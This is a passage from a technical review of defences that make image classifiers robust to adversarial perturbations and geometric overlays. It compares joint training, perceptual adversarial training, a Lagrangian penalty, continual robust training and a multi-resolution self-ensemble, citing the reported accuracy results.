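If a model fails on black shapes because its training included only white ones, black shapes can be added to the training. Researchers have extended this idea by training on several kinds of perturbation at once, defining one broad set meant to include most of them, and updating a model whenever a new attack appears. Others have tried to build networks that resist attacks without training on them. Most of the evidence concerns small pixel changes, warps and colour shifts, so it applies only indirectly to overlays.

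### Training on several kinds at once

Suppose a defender expects n sets of perturbations, S₁ to Sₙ. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on all of them. The average method searches each set for its most harmful perturbation and trains on all n results:

min over θ of E [ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum method runs the same searches but trains only on the result with the highest loss:

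min over θ of E [ maxᵢ max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Both methods search one set at a time. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merge the searches into one, which they call multi steepest descent. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. Use it to take a separate trial step for each kind of perturbation. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only a few values with the largest gradients.
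3. Pull each trial result back into its own budget.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

The final perturbation always fits one of the budgets. But the search can switch between kinds of perturbation along the way, so it can find ones that separate searches would miss.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. A specialist is a model that trained only on the attack in that row.

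| Attack in the test | Specialist | Average | Maximum | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | 50.7 | 42.5 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| ℓ1, budget 12 | 7.9 | 54.0 | 39.4 | 53.0 |
| All three | 27.5 (ℓ2 specialist) | 40.6 | 34.9 | 47.0 |
| None | 73.3 to 90.2 | 84.6 | 81.0 | 81.1 |

The combined search scored less than three points below the ℓ∞ specialist and had the best accuracy against all three attacks. The ℓ1 row overstates the benefit of joint training because the ℓ1 specialist failed. It classified 69.1% of images correctly under PGD but only 8.4% under an attack that uses the model's predictions instead of its gradients.

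The loss of accuracy is clearer on MNIST. The combined search reached 62.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, far below the specialist's 90.3%, although it came within five points of the specialists on ℓ2 and ℓ1. Against all three attacks it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the maximum and 34.9% for the average. The average had beaten the maximum on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't tell in advance which of the two will work better. Both were also hard to tune. Only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried got the maximum method above 40% on MNIST, while about 40% of them got the combined search above 50%.

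Joint training takes more computation because the program has to search for every kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the separate searches took 40, 50 and 50 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. The combined search took 50 steps, each with three forward passes and one backward pass. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, the three separate searches together need about 3.5 times as much computation as the ℓ∞ specialist's search, and the combined search needs about twice as much.

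A developer could apply the average or maximum formula to overlays unchanged by treating circles, polygons and stripes as separate sets. The combined search is harder to adapt because pulling a perturbation back to the nearest valid overlay means finding the best-fitting shape, spacing, colour and opacity, while pulling it back into an ℓp budget takes a short calculation. Different colours may not need separate sets, since colour is a continuous setting in the blending formula and one search can move from white to black.

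Maini and colleagues compared these methods on small or sparse pixel changes, not on overlays. Someone deploying a jointly trained model would still have to assume either that training covered the perturbations attackers will use or that it also protects against those it left out.

### A budget measured in network features

A defender who can't list every attack could instead define one set broad enough to contain most of them. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to include every change that people wouldn't notice. They measure visibility with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network computes for two images:

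d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

To compute φ, the program runs an image through the network and records the features at every position in several layers. It scales the features at each position to a total length of 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins everything into one long list. Perceptual adversarial training then minimises the worst-case loss within a budget for this distance:

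min over θ of E [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The search is more complicated than PGD because bringing an image back within the budget requires solving another optimisation problem. During training, the researchers skip that step and subtract a penalty from the loss when the distance exceeds ε, so some training images slightly exceed the budget. The features can come from the model in training or from a separate network, such as AlexNet, an early image classifier.

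To check the distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the share of pairs that people called different correlated at 0.94 with the AlexNet distance.

The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The mixed model trained on one randomly chosen attack at a time, and the perceptual model used its own features to measure distance.

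| Attack in the test | Specialist | Random mix of attacks | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 55.7 | 38.3 | 45.0 |
| ℓ2 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 74.8 | 61.3 | 53.0 |
| Warp | 65.3 | 1.4 | 51.3 |
| Recolouring | 69.3 | 32.5 | 45.1 |
| All five | 12.3 (ℓ2 specialist) | 0.9 | 32.5 |
| None | 75.3 to 90.1 | 78.6 | 72.6 |

Perceptual training never outperformed a model trained specifically against a given attack, but it was by far the best against all five attacks together, without training directly on any of them. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 16.5 points lower than an ordinary model's.

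Perceptual training had a smaller advantage over joint training on CIFAR-10. The maximum method got 21.4% of images right under every attack and 84.0% right on clean images. Perceptual training with the model's own features reached 21.9% and 82.4%. With AlexNet features, it reached 27.8% but only 71.6% on clean images. Laidlaw and colleagues report that perceptual training took a quarter of the time, so its main benefits there were speed and not needing a list of attacks.

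Perceptual training also left the model vulnerable within its own threat model. A stronger attack using the same perceptual distance reduced the ImageNet model's accuracy to 2.4%. The model may have done better against the five other attacks because they search only small parts of the perceptual set.

#### Whether a strong overlay fits the budget

A strong overlay probably falls outside such a budget. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the budget for changes that people don't notice, and say that patches may lie outside it because people can see them. People can also see a half-transparent grid of circles, so it may lie outside the budget too.

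The formula allows a rough estimate. Suppose φ uses five layers, as AlexNet's convolutional part has, and an overlay changes the features at half of the positions in each layer. Because the features at each position have length 1, the overlay can only rotate them. If it rotates them by an angle t, the squared distance is:

d² = 5 × ½ × (2 − 2 cos t) = 5(1 − cos t)

Laidlaw and colleagues used a budget of 0.5 in their perceptual attacks on CIFAR-10. The overlay fits that budget only if t is less than about 18 degrees. A pattern strong enough to make a classifier confuse unrelated objects presumably rotates many features by more than that.

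The LPIPS distance may still underrate some parts of an overlay. Inside a shape, the picture keeps its pattern at lower contrast, and scaling the features to length 1 removes much of the effect of that change. Most of the distance would then come from the edges of the shapes, which add features that weren't in the photograph. Measuring the distance for overlays of different opacities would show whether this is true, but nobody appears to have published such measurements. The 2024 benchmark by Jabary and colleagues includes LPIPS only as a quarter of a combined quality score, so the LPIPS values can't be recovered from it.

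Raising the perturbation budget enough to include strong overlays would probably also allow changes that make an image's original label wrong, as happens with ordinary pixel changes when ε is too large.

None of the five attacks in the ImageNet table is an overlay, so a deployer would have to assume that resistance to changes people can't see carries over to an obvious pattern. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, training on small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations gave almost no protection against coloured polygons, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

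### A penalty that adjusts to each image

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that perceptual training owes its success less to the perceptual distance than to the penalty in its search. They keep the penalty but replace the distance with the ordinary ℓ2 size of the perturbation:

max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂ ]

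The perturbation δ has no fixed size limit. The search enlarges it only while the gain in loss exceeds the penalty, so the effective limit varies from image to image. Suppose the penalty λ is 1 per unit of perturbation. If the first unit raises the loss on a photograph by 3, the second by 1.5 and the third by 0.4, the search stops after two units. If the first unit raises the loss on another photograph by only 0.6, the search leaves that photograph almost unchanged.

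In practice, images that the model classifies confidently and correctly receive large perturbations, while those it confidently misclassifies receive almost none. The program starts with a small penalty and large steps to reach a region of high loss. It then raises the penalty and shortens the steps to bring the perturbation back towards the original image. This takes at least five steps.

The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect better transfer. At the point where the search stops, a slightly larger perturbation would raise the loss at a rate of λ per unit. Low loss on the training perturbations therefore implies fairly low loss on other perturbations, as long as their ℓ2 sizes differ only slightly.

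Overlays are usually too large to fit within the ℓ2 budget used in training. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If shapes at opacity 0.3 cover half of it and differ from the pixels beneath by 0.5, the overlay changes 1,536 numbers by 0.15 each. Its ℓ2 size is 0.15 × √1,536, or about 5.9. Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained their ordinary ℓ2 model with a budget of 1.3. The overlay would fit within that budget only if its opacity were below 0.07.

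Although the Lagrangian method has no hard limit, its search is also unlikely to produce anything like an overlay. The penalty favours perturbations that raise the loss a lot for their size, whereas much of an overlay's size comes from pixel changes that barely affect the loss or even lower it.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested their models on unseen attacks that included fog, snow, striped noise, warps and recolouring. They report average accuracy 5.9% higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% higher on ImageNet-100 than the best competing methods, with all methods adjusted to similar clean accuracy. Fog and snow are visible patterns laid over a picture, so these tests are closer to overlays than the tests used for perceptual training. But they don't include a regular grid of shapes, and an average over several attacks can hide a failure on one of them.

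### Adding defences as attacks appear

Another option is to update the model when new attacks appear. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* starts with a model trained on one attack and fine-tunes it for ten passes through the data each time the defender learns of another. This fine-tuning can cause forgetting, where the model loses its protection against earlier attacks.

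To limit this, the researchers penalise the largest distance between the model's class scores for an image and for its perturbed version:

λ · max over x′ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here h gives the class scores, and S is the set of perturbations the attack can use during training. Variation regularisation, the earlier method by Dai and colleagues, instead compares two perturbed versions of the same image.

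The penalty comes from a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. Apart from a small sampling error, the difference is at most a constant times the sum of the distances the two attacks can move the class scores. Unlike the earlier bound by Dai and colleagues, this bound doesn't require the new attack's set of perturbations to include all the training perturbations, so it also applies to white and black overlays, where neither set includes the other. A defender can't calculate either bound for an unknown attack.

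#### How much the models forgot

On CIFAR-10, the researchers introduced ℓ2 perturbations, warps, ℓ∞ perturbations and recolouring, in that order. They compared three ways to fine-tune. The simplest trains only on the newest attack. Another picks one known attack for each batch, favouring those that cause high loss. The third, which needs the most compute, tries every known attack on each image and trains on the worst result.

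The table follows accuracy under warps as later attacks arrive. Models with the penalty used it from the start.

| Fine-tuning method | Warps, after adding warps | Warps, after adding ℓ∞ | Warps, after adding recolouring | All four attacks, at the end | Hours for the three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.5 | 47.3 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 10.7 |
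| One known attack per batch | 54.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 65.1 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 9.7 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 58.7 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 18.1 |

Training only on the newest attack erased nearly all the protection against warps within two updates. The penalty slowed this loss of protection but didn't stop it. Returning to old attacks during fine-tuning helped more, and combining this with the penalty worked almost as well as trying every attack on every image.

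How much a model forgets also depends on which attack it is trained on next. Without the penalty, training on warps alone lowered accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations from 69.7% to 45.5%. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations then raised it to 70.5%, presumably because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations are both pixel noise.

The penalty roughly halved update time compared with trying every attack, but it raised initial training time from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. The two methods therefore took almost the same total time, about 27 hours. The penalty mainly helps a defender who needs to respond quickly once the model is in use.

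Training on all four attacks from the beginning with the maximum method took 61.1 hours and reached 37.4% against all of them. Picking an attack at random for each batch took 13.2 hours and reached 30.8%. This is surprisingly high, because the random mix in Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests reached only 0.7% against a similar group of attacks. The two studies used different networks and ℓ2 budgets, so it is unclear why random mixing worked in one and failed in the other. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch gave better protection than the series of updates.

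#### Updating a model for new overlays

The researchers trained ImageNette models on one attack and fine-tuned them on another, across 144 pairs of attacks. One of the attacks, Kaleidoscope from ImageNet-UA, uses coloured polygons and is close to an overlay. When a model trained on warps was fine-tuned on polygons, adding the penalty during fine-tuning raised its accuracy against both attacks together by 8.7 points. So the penalty can help a model add a defence against polygons while keeping an older one, but this result doesn't show that it protects a model that hasn't trained on polygons.

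Returning to old attacks would take little extra computation when the overlays are drawn at random, since the program only has to render the old patterns again. Nobody appears to have measured whether a model trained on white shapes loses its robustness to them after training on black ones.

A defender who relies on updates must notice each new overlay, reproduce it well enough to train on, and accept errors in the meantime. Reproducing a pattern is feasible, since Jabary and colleagues rebuilt several hCaptcha patterns in software. Keeping up with changes may be harder, because Jabary saw hCaptcha change its defences almost every week, and an uploader trying to evade a content filter could change an overlay's colours in seconds.

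### Robustness without training on the attack

A network that resisted perturbations by design would avoid the problem of choosing which ones to train on. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed such a design in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their multi-resolution self-ensemble combines many predictions from a single network:

- The program shrinks the image to several sizes, adds random noise, enlarges each copy to the original size and adds more noise. It then stacks the copies and gives them to the network together.
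- Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each make their own prediction.
- A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions in a way that keeps any one layer from dominating.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across layers from every layer's score. Finally, for each class, it uses the score at a fixed rank among the layers, such as the third highest.

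Suppose one layer scores "cat" 5 and "dog" 3, a second scores them 4 and 2, and an attack makes a third score them 0 and 20. Averaging the scores would favour "dog", by 8.3 to 3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves "cat" with 0, 0 and −20 and "dog" with −2, −2 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. Finally, it takes the second-highest score for each class, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so it predicts "cat".

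#### The re-evaluation

The design's creators reported that, without adversarial training, it reached a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained models with the published code and attacked them with increasingly strong methods in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset.

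| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Much of the apparent robustness came from misleading gradients. The random noise made the loss jump between nearby images, and CrossMax made it even harder for an attack to find a useful direction. Averaging many gradients reduced the effect of the noise. To avoid CrossMax, the researchers made a copy of the model that used a simple average instead, searched for perturbations against that copy and applied them to the original model.

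In the first version of the re-evaluation, the attack ran in several stages and mistakenly measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's result instead of the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that its perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. He concluded that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" under attacks that stayed within the limit.

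The figures in the table come from the corrected version, in which Zhang and colleagues fixed the error and added results from a separate evaluation. They show that the self-ensemble is a poor substitute for adversarial training against small perturbations. Its accuracy of 11% is above zero, so Fort may be right in a narrow sense, but it is far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached years earlier with PGD training at about the same budget.

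#### Tests on geometric overlays

These results don't settle how the design handles overlays. A fixed overlay doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't stop it. Jabary and colleagues ran out of time to include the self-ensemble in their 2024 benchmark, but Jabary tested a version of it on CIFAR-10 for his thesis. He used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with and without light adversarial training on FGSM examples.

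Of the 96 patterns described earlier, he chose the three that did the most damage to the ensemble. All three were coloured triangles with two concentric copies, in rows of two, four or ten. He applied them at opacities of about 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.5.

Opacity affected accuracy much more than spacing did. Each doubling of the opacity lowered accuracy by at least ten points, while changing the number of triangles per row changed it by only one to five. The small effect of spacing is a little surprising for a design that uses several resolutions. Shrinking a picture from 32 to 8 pixels wide averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which should blur a row of ten triangles into a nearly even tint but leave a row of two visible. If this blurring helped, the ensemble should have been much more accurate on the fine pattern than on the coarse one.

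Light FGSM training helped against strong overlays. The FGSM-trained ensemble overtook the version without it at opacities between about 0.13 and 0.25, and it still classified more than half of the images correctly at 0.5. The thesis contradicts itself about which version was better on clean images, but the crossover implies that it was the one without FGSM training. The improvement suggests that training on small perturbations can help some models with overlays, unlike in the ImageNet tests with polygons found by a search. The results may differ because the task was easier, the attack was weaker or the model was an ensemble.

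Jabary also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on overlays without the ensemble. He varied the number of passes through the data and the share of overlaid images, then tested each copy on the same pattern and opacity it was trained on. The best copies reached nearly 80% accuracy and outperformed the ensemble. Like the more detailed experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues, this result suggests that overlay training works on familiar overlays.

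Jabary concludes that the ensemble resists all the patterns, whereas a fine-tuned network resists only those it trained on. His tests don't establish this limit on fine-tuned networks, because they use the same pattern for training and testing. The ResNet50 results of Zimmerli and colleagues count against it, since protection carried over well to new shapes and partly to new colours. The claim about the ensemble also has an exception, since with ten triangles per row at high opacity, even the FGSM-trained ensemble did worse than an ordinary network fine-tuned on clean images. Jabary calls this a rare anomaly, found in less than 1% of all experiments.

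Of the methods in this section, the self-ensemble has the most direct evidence on overlays it never trained on, but that evidence covers only small images in ten classes and three fixed patterns. Jabary picked the patterns in advance and didn't search for a harmful overlay for each image. He found that gradient attacks on the whole ensemble mostly failed, while attacks on particular layers could reduce the accuracy of the version without FGSM training almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that misleading gradients explain the difference. To test the ensemble against a determined attacker, researchers would therefore need to try many overlays directly, without relying on its gradients.
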